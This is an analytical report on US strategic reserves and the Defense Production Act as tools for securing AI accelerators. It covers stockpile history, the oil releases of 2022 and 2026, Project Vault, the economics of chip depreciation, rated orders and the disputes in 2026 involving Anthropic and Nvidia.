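A government that buys scarce goods before an emergency doesn't have to seize them later, and no owner can sue it for using them. The United States has long kept several such reserves, including crude oil and materials for wartime industry. In 2026 it began another, for minerals that civilian manufacturers need. Metals and crude oil are mostly as useful after ten years in storage as when they were bought. An AI chip can also survive ten years in a dry warehouse, but almost nobody would want to use it by then.

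### The National Defense Stockpile

Congress founded the National Defense Stockpile in 1939 and then barely funded it. *Emergency Access to Strategic and Critical Materials* (Keys 2023) puts stockpile funding between 1938 and 1941 at $74.5 million. During the war, a state-owned company had to spend $2.75 billion on 50 metals and minerals from 51 countries. The armed services later told Congress that a properly funded stockpile, begun in the early 1930s, could have made most of those purchases unnecessary.

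A 1946 law made the stockpile permanent, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *The Rise and Fall of the US Strategic Mineral*. Congress appropriated about $94 billion (in 2024 dollars) between 1939 and 1969, and by Keys's figures roughly three quarters of that came in fiscal years 1950 and 1951, around the outbreak of the Korean War. By 1961 the government was storing 46 million tons at more than 200 sites. In 1990 the stockpile still held more than 90 materials worth nearly $24 billion, adjusted for inflation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Stockpile Gap*.

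After the Cold War ended, planners assumed they would have seven to nine years' warning of a large war, enough time to buy everything again. The Defense Department declared more than 99 per cent of the inventory surplus, and Congress authorised its sale. Between 2002 and 2022 Congress moved more than $6 billion of the proceeds to purposes unrelated to stockpiling. By March 2023 the remaining materials were worth $912.3 million.

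CSIS's *Unleashing America's Mineral Potential* calls the sale a strategic miscalculation, because China was building its dominance in minerals during the same years. This is partly hindsight. In 1992 it was reasonable to assume a long warning period, and holding tens of billions of dollars in metal for a war nobody expected would have been hard to defend. The worse mistake was that Congress was still draining the fund in the 2010s, because a warning period only helps if somebody starts buying when the warning comes.

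The Pentagon's 2023 assessment assumed a year of fighting, including an attack on American territory, followed by three years of rebuilding. It found shortfalls in 88 materials worth $14.83 billion. The existing stock would cover about 6 per cent of that. Most of the shortfall by value was in materials for essential civilian industries, not weapons. Buying has since resumed. Mondaq's *Breaking China's Stranglehold* put the stockpile at 37 materials and about $1.15 billion in February 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *DLA Puts $2B Toward National Defense Stockpile Materials* reports that the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages the stockpile, committed $2 billion to purchases in fiscal 2026.

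The president can release materials in a declared war or national emergency, or whenever he (or an under secretary to whom he has delegated the power) finds that national defence requires it. The law forbids using the stockpile for economic or budgetary purposes. That ban has been hard to keep, since a buyer this large affects prices whatever its intentions. Early stockpile reports kept purchase plans secret for this reason. In 1976 a mining lobby told Congress that the stockpile had "an extremely disruptive influence" on metal markets, and Senator William Proxmire complained that governments had used it to balance budgets and steady prices. Today the official in charge describes most critical-mineral purchases as "demand signals" to American producers, according to ExecutiveGov. Under the law, the stockpile is meant to encourage domestic sources, so this is probably legal, but the line between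 it and economic policy is hard to draw.

### The Strategic Petroleum Reserve

Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. The Energy Department stores the crude in salt caverns along the coasts of Texas and Louisiana, and according to Mondaq it held about 415 million barrels in early 2026. The president can order a large release after finding a severe interruption of supply, and smaller ones for lesser shortages. The department usually auctions the oil, or lends it to companies that return it later with some extra barrels. The reserve adds to supply and leaves allocation to the market price, so the department doesn't have to decide which refineries or drivers should get the oil. This is a large practical advantage over the wartime metal controls.

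In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Joe Biden ordered the release of 180 million barrels of oil over six months. Part of this counted towards the 183 million barrels that members of the International Energy Agency released together that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026). The US Treasury estimated in July 2022 that American and allied releases had lowered the price of petrol by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the model used, and it came from the administration that had ordered the release. Still, a fall of some tens of cents is plausible for an extra million barrels a day. The government sold the oil for about $95 a barrel on average and later bought some of it back for less than $80.

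The oil shock of 2026 was a much harder test. War in the Middle East began on 28 February, and exports through the Strait of Hormuz fell below 10 per cent of their earlier level. On 11 March the agency's 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels. The Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026) announced the American share, which was about two fifths of the oil in the country's caverns. Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026) quotes the department's estimate that delivery would take about 120 days. At that rate, the American oil could come out at only 1.4 million barrels a day.

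Before the war, roughly 20 million barrels a day passed through the strait. If 18 million stopped and none found another route, the whole 400-million-barrel release would replace 22 days of the lost flow. Employ America, an economic policy group, accepted that the shock was far larger than the release but valued it as a credible sign that governments would use their reserves. The Institute for Energy Research's *U.S. Will Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* points out that oil went back above $100 a barrel anyway, after Iran attacked two tankers. Nobody knows what the price would have been without the release, so this doesn't show that it failed. It does show that a reserve can soften a shortage for a few months but can't replace a supply region that stays closed. Taiwan supplies a much larger share of the world's AI chips than the Gulf does of its oil.

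### Project Vault

The defence stockpile is for war, but China's 2025 export restrictions on rare earths hurt private manufacturers in peacetime. The Trump administration therefore announced Project Vault, a critical minerals reserve, in February 2026. *What is Project Vault and the U.S. Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve?*, from the government's Export-Import Bank (EXIM), describes it as an independently governed public-private partnership. EXIM lends up to $10 billion. Private investors invest up to $1.67 billion in preferred shares, according to the Atlantic Council's *Key questions on how Project Vault can secure minerals supplies*. Press reports round the total to $12 billion.

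Manufacturers decide what Vault buys. A company commits to purchase certain minerals at a set price and pays the cost of the loan and the storage, much like an insurance premium. Commodity traders find the material for a fee. In normal times the company may draw on its share if it pays to replace what it takes, and the limits loosen in a major disruption. The Atlantic Council stresses that Vault, unlike oil reserves, sells its minerals back to the firms that made the commitments and not to the open market, so a company outside the scheme gets no help from it.

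NDTV's *Trump's Mineral Reserve Plans To Buy Rare Earths From China* reports that officials admitted Vault's first purchases may come from China, the supplier it is meant to guard against. Later purchases will favour American and then allied producers. It makes sense to stockpile from the dominant supplier while it still sells, and a chip reserve would have to do the same with Taiwan.

Vault was filling slowly in its first year. *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026) reports that the traders Glencore and Mercuria committed $1 billion in September. The first trial shipment, 12,000 tonnes of Congolese copper, arrived in October, according to Shanghai Metals Market. Even at $15,000 a tonne, it would be worth $180 million, or 1.5 per cent of Vault's planned size. Also in October, Vault's executive chairman said that it was talking to more than 70 companies and would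 soon choose a first group of about a dozen manufacturers for loans of up to $1 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (2026). MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026) reports that defence firms already worried that Vault's purchases would push up the price of scarce materials. This worry is stronger for AI chips, because other customers have already booked most of the output.

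### What a warehouse of accelerators would cost

Crude oil stored since 1985 still makes petrol as well as new crude does. A three-year-old accelerator still runs, but the same money would now buy much more computing power.

Let *d* be the number of years in which performance per dollar doubles. A sum that buys one unit of computing power today then buys 2^(t/d) units after *t* years. So replacing the power of a chip that has spent *t* years in storage costs only this fraction of its original price:

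relative value = 2^(−t/d)

Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that *d* was about 2.1 years for processors used in machine learning. A reserve of 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each would cost $4 billion. Nvidia's chief executive gave $30,000 to $40,000 as the price of a Blackwell chip in 2024, and sellers have had little reason to cut prices since. The $4 billion could otherwise have been invested or used to reduce the public debt. At a reasonable rate of 5 per cent, that forgone return is $200 million a year, without compounding.

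| Years in storage | Relative value | Cost of replacing its computing power | Loss of value | Cost of idle capital | Total cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | $2.9 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 2 | 0.52 | $2.1 billion | $1.9 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 3 | 0.37 | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 5 | 0.19 | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $4.2 billion |

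After five years, the cost of waiting exceeds the purchase price. The result depends on the doubling time, *d*, but not enough to make stockpiling worthwhile. After three years, the chips keep half their value if the doubling time is three years, and a quarter if it is one and a half years. The government could instead keep the reserve up to date by selling the chips every year and buying new ones, but this would cost about $1.3 billion a year, a third of the reserve's value, for as long as the reserve exists.

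These figures exclude the building, its cooling and its power connection. If the $4 billion covered the servers as well, the rest would cost another $2.7 billion, based on Deloitte's estimate that servers make up about 60 per cent of a data centre's cost. A country that stockpiled chips without preparing a data centre would have them on the first day of the crisis but might need a year or two to find somewhere to run them.

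In a race, the growth of everybody else's computing power matters more than the stored chips' loss of value. If the installed base triples every year, as in the earlier example, a stockpile equal to 10 per cent of it will equal less than half a per cent three years later. Oil reserves don't have this problem because the world's oil consumption grows far more slowly.

The case for stockpiling is stronger if supply is suddenly lost. The formula compares a stored chip with the new ones on sale, and a blockade would leave few of those, so the reserve would stop losing relative value when the fabs shut. It would lose money in quiet years, as any insurance does, but $1.3 billion a year is small next to the damage from Taiwan being cut off. However, the reserve would hold only accelerators, and most essential services would be short of ordinary chips instead.

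### Older chips in the shortage of 2026

The CNAS study found that an H100 rented for more in 2026 than several years earlier, whereas by the formula the computing power of one bought in 2023 should have cost about 63 per cent less by 2026. Resale prices should partly follow rents, because the buyer of a used chip is paying for the rent it can still earn, though a cautious buyer would pay less in case the shortage ends.

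The formula still describes what happens when anybody who wants new chips can buy them, but in the shortage people who couldn't get new chips bid for old ones. For the rent on a three-year-old chip to stay level, computing power has to cost about 2.7 times what the trend predicts (1 divided by 0.37). So the depreciation curve alone isn't a sufficient argument against stockpiling chips, because the reserve keeps its value in the conditions for which a government would have built it.

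Yet a government that had stored H100s in 2023 would still have done worse than one that had used them. At an illustrative $2 an hour, a chip in constant use earns about $52,000 in three years before electricity and staff, more than the $40,000 price assumed above. A stored chip would have earned nothing and would be worth, at best, roughly what it cost. High rents make stored chips more valuable, but they also increase the income lost by leaving them idle. Stockpiling oil doesn't involve the same trade-off, because oil is consumed when it is used, while an accelerator that has run for three years is usually still available when the emergency comes.

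### What Chinese companies stored before the export bans

Chinese technology companies have stockpiled AI hardware because American export controls gave them reason to expect a cut-off. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion of this was for some 100,000 A800 processors to be delivered that year, a model that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the rules then in force. The other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024. In October 2023, before the later deliveries were due, Washington banned the A800 as well. Ordering chips in advance is therefore an unreliable way to stockpile them if the government imposing the controls can still stop the shipment.

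Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2023 that the company had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China, enough for at least a couple more generations of its main model. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and Tencent had good reason to sound unworried.

The hedge fund High-Flyer, which later founded the AI company DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors before the first controls of October 2022. The cluster gave DeepSeek's researchers hardware that they could no longer have bought legally, and years of practice using it, though it wasn't strictly a stockpile because the machines were running.

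Companies also stockpiled parts. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) ahead of expected American restrictions, which arrived that December. China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. Huawei designs its own processors, and it had more reason to stockpile memory because Chinese factories could make less advanced processors but had no comparable HBM.

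Stockpiling made more sense for these firms than it would for the American government. The doubling time in the formula should be based on the chips the holder could otherwise obtain. A company cut off from Nvidia's newest products has worse alternatives, so its old chips hold their value for longer at home. Chips stockpiled in 2023 still fall behind those its American rivals are using.

### Stocks of parts, compulsory inventories and public data centres

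Some products in the chip supply chain hold their value in storage much more like copper than like accelerators. The microcontroller in a car or a water pump may stay in production for a decade almost unchanged, so a year's supply for hospitals, power grids and telephone networks would lose little value in storage. The same is true of power supplies, network parts and cooling pumps for existing data centres. A spare part stays useful for as long as the machine it fits, and replacing a failed part preserves the value of the whole machine.

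The case for stockpiling raw inputs is weaker. Blank wafers keep well, and so do gases in proper containers, but they only help a country that has working fabs. The Council on Foreign Relations makes the same criticism of the US defence stockpile as a whole, saying that it holds mainly raw materials, which the country may lack the factories to process, and that it may have to hold components or finished goods instead. If Taiwan's fabs closed, extra wafers in Arizona would help little, because the plants there can already buy wafers and have no spare capacity. The case for storing gases is somewhat stronger. Fabs use helium for cooling, and Qatar, which has produced roughly 30 per cent of the world's supply, exports it through the Strait of Hormuz. American and Korean fabs could therefore have needed a helium reserve in 2026 even though Taiwan was at peace.

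Finished but unpackaged processor dies come somewhere in between. By Epoch AI's timings, a stock of dies and matching memory would cut the wait for a finished accelerator from about 16 weeks to 8, if a packaging plant outside Taiwan could take the work. But dies go out of date as fast as the chips they go into. So does HBM, because each generation of accelerator needs a particular kind. Ordinary DRAM goes out of date more slowly, and a government would do well to buy it during one of the memory industry's regular slumps.

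A state can also make companies hold the stocks. The IEA counts 600 million barrels of oil that industry holds under government obligation, on top of 1.2 billion barrels of emergency stockpiles. A similar rule could require cloud companies to keep some months of spare parts. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that private stocks are closer to their users and more spread out, and that they work best where the commercial market is broad. A rule could also cover accelerators, with each firm installing its oldest stock first. If no chip waited longer than a month, for example, each would lose only about 3 per cent of its value in storage. But the loss would recur with each new batch, so a permanent buffer of 100,000 chips would still cost well over $1 billion a year, which companies would pass on to customers. Imposing such a rule during a shortage would also make the shortage worse, because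 companies would have to hold back chips they could otherwise use.

No comparable objection applies to accelerators that are used every day and reassigned to other users in an emergency. During the pandemic, the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave researchers time on supercomputers owned by government laboratories, universities and companies. In 2021 the White House's National Science and Technology Council proposed making this arrangement permanent in *National Strategic Computing Reserve*, a plan for a standing coalition of computer owners and experts that the government could call on in a crisis. The plan relied on agreements and trained people being ready beforehand rather than on stored hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations asks for more money for physical stocks, $2 billion for materials needed for AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, but it also leaves finished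 accelerators off its list.

A public data centre with the same 100,000 chips would lose value as fast as the warehouse in the table, but scientists could use the chips until an emergency, and the power, cooling and staff would already be in place. Any computing time used for the emergency would be taken from researchers. A hospital that relies on the facility could tolerate this much less easily than a climate modelling project that can wait until autumn, so the operator would need to choose tenants whose work can stop.

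The government could get a similar right without owning the machines. American airlines already promise aircraft to the military for emergencies through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in return for peacetime business. A cloud company could similarly sell the government the right to take over a stated number of chips at a few days' notice and an agreed hourly price. Settling the price beforehand would avoid most of the kind of dispute over long-lease and short-let rates that followed the army's seizure of the General Motors warehouse. Such contracts would not increase the world's supply of chips, though, and if every large customer had one, the government would again have to decide whose contract came first.

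## Priority orders for chips under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it ahead of its commercial customers' orders. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's note to clients, cites an official count of more than 2.5 million such "rated" contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, or almost a thousand a day. Most are for ordinary military supplies, and the suppliers' other customers probably never notice. But AI chip suppliers have no spare capacity in 2026, so their other customers would notice a large rated order.

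### What remains of the 1950 Act

Congress passed the Act early in the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

| Title | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority orders and allocation | In force |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production | In force |
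| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Controls on credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, industry surveys, voluntary agreements, expiry date | In force |

Title I matters most for chips. The Commerce Department's regulations create two grades of rated order, DO and DX. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both. If two orders of the same grade conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date comes first. The Pentagon keeps DX for a short list of programmes, and only its two most senior officials can add to that list. This restriction has so far prevented the overuse that ruined the A-1 rating in 1942. It also helps that the military buys only a small share of what most industries make. If the government wanted most of a year's AI chips, nearly all the orders would be DO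 orders, and the ratings would do little to determine which came first.

Title I also allows allocation, under which the government can make a supplier reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived, order it to do or not do something, or cap the quantity of a good that may go to a particular use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the civilian market so badly as to cause "appreciable hardship". High-bandwidth memory would probably meet the first condition in 2026. The second is a matter of judgement, and courts would be reluctant to overrule a president on it.

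Title III lets the president fund new supply by making or guaranteeing loans, subsidising production, or committing to buy goods before they are made. A purchase commitment would ease the chipmakers' fear of building too much. But the sums have been small by the standards of chipmaking. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations since fiscal 2020. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, roughly half of what TSMC alone plans to invest in 2026, and much of the request was for chemicals, minerals and munitions. The aid can go only to businesses in the United States, Canada and, in certain circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom, which excludes the fabs in Taiwan and the memory plants in South Korea.

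Title VII lets the president demand information from companies, and lets competitors cooperate under voluntary agreements without breaking antitrust law. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that in June 2026, after nine months of preparation, President Donald Trump used the power over voluntary agreements to help munitions makers work on shared problems. Chip designers could use the same protection to swap memory or packaging slots in an emergency, though an agreement that took nine months to arrange would come too late for most of the emergency.

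Because the other four titles have lapsed, the government can't use the Act to take chips from their owner or to cap what other customers pay. A separate provision with no expiry date also bars wage or price controls unless Congress authorises them first. So a rated order gives the government its chips at the normal price, while other customers bid for the rest.

### A rated order for 50,000 accelerators

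A hypothetical supplier ships 100,000 accelerators a month and has sold all its output for the next twelve months. A defence agency sends it a DO-rated order for 50,000 accelerators to be delivered in the first half of month three.

The supplier has about three weeks to reply. It cannot refuse just because it has promised the chips to others. If it physically can't deliver by the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can manage. The regulations allow it to refuse for some ordinary commercial reasons, such as the buyer not accepting its usual payment terms. Wilfully refusing without such a reason is a crime, with a maximum fine of $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a chip company, but its executives would worry about prison.

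If the supplier can't otherwise meet the delivery date, the regulations require it to divert goods in production, or even finished goods awaiting delivery to someone else. The agency could therefore get its accelerators in weeks instead of waiting four months for new ones. If the supplier needs more parts, it passes the rating down to its own suppliers, who must also put the order first. This duty applies only within the United States. The Pentagon has supply arrangements with several allies, including South Korea and the Netherlands, but companies there join voluntarily.

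The regulations let the supplier decide which unrated customers wait. It could deliver all their chips half a month late from month three onwards, which would affect a million chips and add up to 500,000 chip-months of delay. Or it could take 50,000 chips from one customer and deliver them ten months late, in month thirteen, when capacity is free again. The total delay is the same either way, but a supplier would be tempted to protect its biggest customers and let small cloud companies wait.

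The agency pays $2 billion for the chips, at $40,000 each. The supplier may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. The delay costs the other customers about $730 million in computing time, and nobody reimburses them. That figure assumes 500,000 chip-months of 730 hours each, at $2 per chip-hour before electricity.

Customers whose chips arrive late because of a priority order can't recover their losses from the supplier. Section 707 of the Act protects a company from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act. In 1976 a federal appeals court threw out a jury award of more than $24 million to Eastern Air Lines, whose jets had arrived late because McDonnell Douglas was giving priority to military work during the Vietnam War. The court applied the protection to delays that followed informal government requests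 as well as formal ratings. But the protection covers only delay that the government caused, so a chip supplier that was already running late would need good records of where its chips went.

Section 707 doesn't make the government reimburse companies, either. The Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about the makers of the herbicide Agent Orange, that the section only protects them from liability. A waiting customer could try to sue the government for taking its property, but *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) suggests that the claim might fail. In that case, a trader had a contract for cheap steel plate, and the government requisitioned the mill's whole output for 1918. The Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but not taken it, so the trader received no compensation.

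A company may refuse a rated order for something it makes only for itself and has not sold in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of output it sold. Nvidia and AMD sell nearly everything they design, so the exemption doesn't help them. Google and Amazon install many of their own chips in their own data centres, and a government that wanted to use those chips would do better to order computing time.

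### Ventilators and vaccines in 2020 and 2021

The pandemic was the most prominent recent test of the Act. On 27 March 2020 Trump ordered his health secretary to use it to make General Motors build ventilators. In April the health department signed a $489 million rated contract for 30,000 machines, which the company finished around the start of September. That was quick for a carmaker, but General Motors had begun working with Ventec, a ventilator company, a week before the order. By September hospitals also needed far fewer machines than officials had feared. The order probably helped General Motors get parts from suppliers, but the episode is much weaker evidence that the Act can force a reluctant manufacturer into a new business.

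Both administrations gave vaccine contracts priority ratings, so the makers had first claim on scarce bags, filters and filling lines. In March 2021 President Joe Biden's administration also paid to convert Merck plants to make the vaccine of its rival Johnson & Johnson. These measures very likely sped up the American programme, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the billions of dollars the government spent at the same time.

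The harm to other buyers is easier to see. Catalent, a contractor, filled vials of Tepezza, Horizon Therapeutics' drug for thyroid eye disease. In December 2020 Horizon announced that rated vaccine orders had taken Catalent's capacity, and patients waited until the spring for normal supplies. Suppliers also put rated orders ahead of those from foreign vaccine makers. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India publicly asked Biden to lift an "embargo" on raw materials. American officials answered, correctly, that there was no export ban, but rated orders were absorbing the output. A big enough rated order for accelerators would delay deliveries to cloud companies in Europe or the Gulf in the same way.

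The government also used allocation: from April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) kept certain masks and gloves for domestic use unless it approved their export. The agency later acknowledged that it may have had too few trained people to manage the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service, and some members of Congress doubted that it was equipped to coordinate the work for the whole government. Eberstadt also had trouble finding staff for his metals plan in 1942.

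Later uses have been smaller. Biden used the Act for fire hoses in 2021 and baby formula in 2022, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*.

### The reporting duty of 2023

The Act's first prominent use for AI was to demand information. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that used the Act's survey power to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal networking. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second of the kind commonly used in training, so it took roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

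Critics objected that Congress had meant the survey power for studying defence suppliers, and that imposing a standing duty to report on an industry required a new law. No court decided the question. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalised it.

The revocation ended the duty but left the survey power in place, so a later president could send out a new questionnaire. This would be a sensible, cheap first step for a government that might one day want to direct computing power, because it would have to locate that computing power before allocating it. However, the register would quickly go out of date, because most of the installed base is less than a year old.

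### The threats against Anthropic and Nvidia

In 2026 officials reportedly considered the Act for a different purpose, as a threat to make companies give way on something else.

The first dispute was with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline and, according to press reports, threatened either to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic was a danger to it. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon chose the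 supply-chain label, and no order under the Act followed.

This left open whether a rated order can demand something the supplier doesn't sell, a legal question that also matters for hardware. The regulations let a supplier refuse such an order. Anthropic could have argued that it had never offered a Claude without its two limits. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under different terms. The statute is broader than the regulations, because it lets the president require performance from anyone he finds capable of it. General Motors had never sold a ventilator but was willing to make them, so its case didn't settle whether the government can compel an unwilling company, such as a chip designer that receives an order for a special military accelerator.

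The second episode began when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, amid a scandal over his private life and reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the following days, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so.

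Three days later the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board. According to Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*, the plan was to divert more of Nvidia's manufacturing capacity to military work unless the company took Huang back. The Post's report did not make clear whether Trump or Vance had heard of the idea. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not seen the talks as a threat.

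A Pentagon official denied all of this, saying that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth, Feinberg nor the under secretary had made such a proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*. Both the report of the conversations and the denial rest on anonymous sources. The pressure from Trump and Vance is much better established, since Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the board.

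Whatever the officials discussed, the Act gives the president no power over who runs a company. Free Press Journal reports that Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, sees no legal basis for overwhelming Nvidia with government orders and thinks export controls would work better. Disrupting Nvidia with orders would also be expensive, because a rated order has to be for goods that the government will pay for. An order for 50,000 accelerators at $40,000 each would bring Nvidia $2 billion, less than 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. To take up a quarter of that revenue, the Pentagon would have to spend about $27 billion in three months. It could do more harm by demanding less profitable products, or by allocating Nvidia's output and telling it whom not to serve, which costs the government almost nothing. But allocation on that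 scale requires the president to make findings about scarcity and hardship, and a judge might well question whether who runs Nvidia has any bearing on either.

A threat to use Title I can work even if the government never carries it out, because a company's board may have to respond within days, before a court could decide how far Title I extends. The legal limits lawyers describe protect a company best when it has time to sue and is willing to offend its regulator.

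### Rented computing time and data centres in use

Title I covers services and facilities as well as materials, so a rated order for cloud computing is probably lawful. An agency could, for example, order the use of 20,000 chips for 90 days from a cloud provider. The provider would have to accept the order and, if it had no spare machines, move other customers off. The regulations explicitly allow the diversion of services that a supplier is already performing for someone else, so an AI developer could lose its cluster in the middle of a training run. No court seems to have ruled on such an order.

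A rated order would suit the government better than seizing the data centre. If it seized the data centre, it would have to compensate everyone with rights in it, possibly at short-term rental rates. Under a rated order, it would pay the provider the usual price, section 707 would protect the provider from its tenants' claims, and *Omnia* suggests that the tenants would get nothing from the Treasury. As a tenant, the AI developer would therefore be worse off than under a seizure, even though a rated order is a milder step.

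The order still has to be for something the provider sells. Companies that build data centres for their own models could rely on the own-use exemption, as long as they haven't rented out capacity in the past two years. To reach them, the government would have to use the president's allocation power, which also covers "facilities". He could perhaps order that a share of a data centre serve only approved users. The findings about scarcity and hardship apply to the distribution of "material", and it is unclear whether computing time counts as material. If it doesn't, the president might be able to ration it without making those findings.

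Priority orders must serve national defence, which the Act defines to include military and energy programmes, homeland security, space, stockpiling and the protection of critical infrastructure. A military training run clearly qualifies, but a run by a private laboratory that hopes to stay ahead of Chinese competitors qualifies only if officials first make it part of a defence programme, which they have considerable freedom to do. A company could also argue that an order for all of its capacity, for years, amounts to requisition, a power that Congress let lapse in 1953. That argument is stronger the longer the order lasts and the less choice it leaves the owner, and it would probably fail against an order for a few weeks of computing time.

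### Domestic customers first: the GAIN AI Act

A rated order helps only the government and its contractors. In 2025 the senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, championed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to all American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. An exporter would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and wasn't giving foreign buyers better terms.

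The Senate put the proposal into its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Microsoft and Amazon, which wanted more chips, supported it. Nvidia lobbied against it, saying that sales abroad did not deprive American customers of anything. The White House also opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final bill in December. A few days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Part of the idea survived in the export rule of January 2026, which requires applicants to show that their sales to China won't leave American customers short.

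In the invented example, the rated order took 50,000 accelerators from whichever commercial customers the supplier chose, most of them probably American, and gave them to a defence agency. A domestic-first rule would instead take chips only from the listed foreign buyers and leave American companies to compete for them at the market price. Officials would not have to judge anyone's needs, but a hospital or an army unit that couldn't afford the market price would gain nothing. The rule also could never free more chips than the supplier was going to export to those countries.

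A domestic-first rule might have freed no chips for American buyers in 2026. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, but none had shipped. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped sending H200s to China. The better argument for the rule is that it might still have kept wafers and memory from going into such chips. In November lawmakers were trying to attach several chip export bills to the next defence bill. One would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and Chinese companies' remote access to them, which goes well beyond giving Americans first refusal.

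The president may not need Congress to impose a domestic-first rule like this. FEMA used Title I to impose one on masks and gloves, and the president could try the same for accelerators if he made the required findings. Export controls would be simpler, as Greenwalt said about Nvidia, because they require no finding of scarcity and the Commerce Department already has the staff to run them.

### An expiry date in December 2026

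The Act has always needed periodic renewal, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times. The recent renewals have been short. Most of its powers expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived them in mid-November until 30 January 2026. The defence act of December 2025 extended them to 30 September 2026. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records that on 2 September 2026 the president signed a temporary spending law, which extended them to 11 December. So at the start of December 2026 the Act had less than two weeks left. Government funding expires on the same day, and The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another round of temporary extensions among the likely outcomes.

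A lapse does not cancel rated orders that suppliers have already accepted. Haynes Boone points out that the Act's expiry clause provides for companies to keep carrying out existing contracts, and that section 707, which protects them from other customers' claims, never expires. During a lapse, agencies may not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, but they can arguably still place new orders under a framework contract that was rated beforehand. An agency that expects to need accelerators would therefore do well to sign a rated, open-quantity framework contract before 11 December. The powers to allocate chips and survey the industry would lapse, but voluntary agreements would continue because Congress exempted them from the expiry date.

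The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included all the fighting in the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed an order that kept priority ratings going for military supplies under other laws, including the compulsory-order power in the Selective Service Act. Those laws are still in force but serve military needs, so another lapse would hurt civilian agencies more than the Pentagon.

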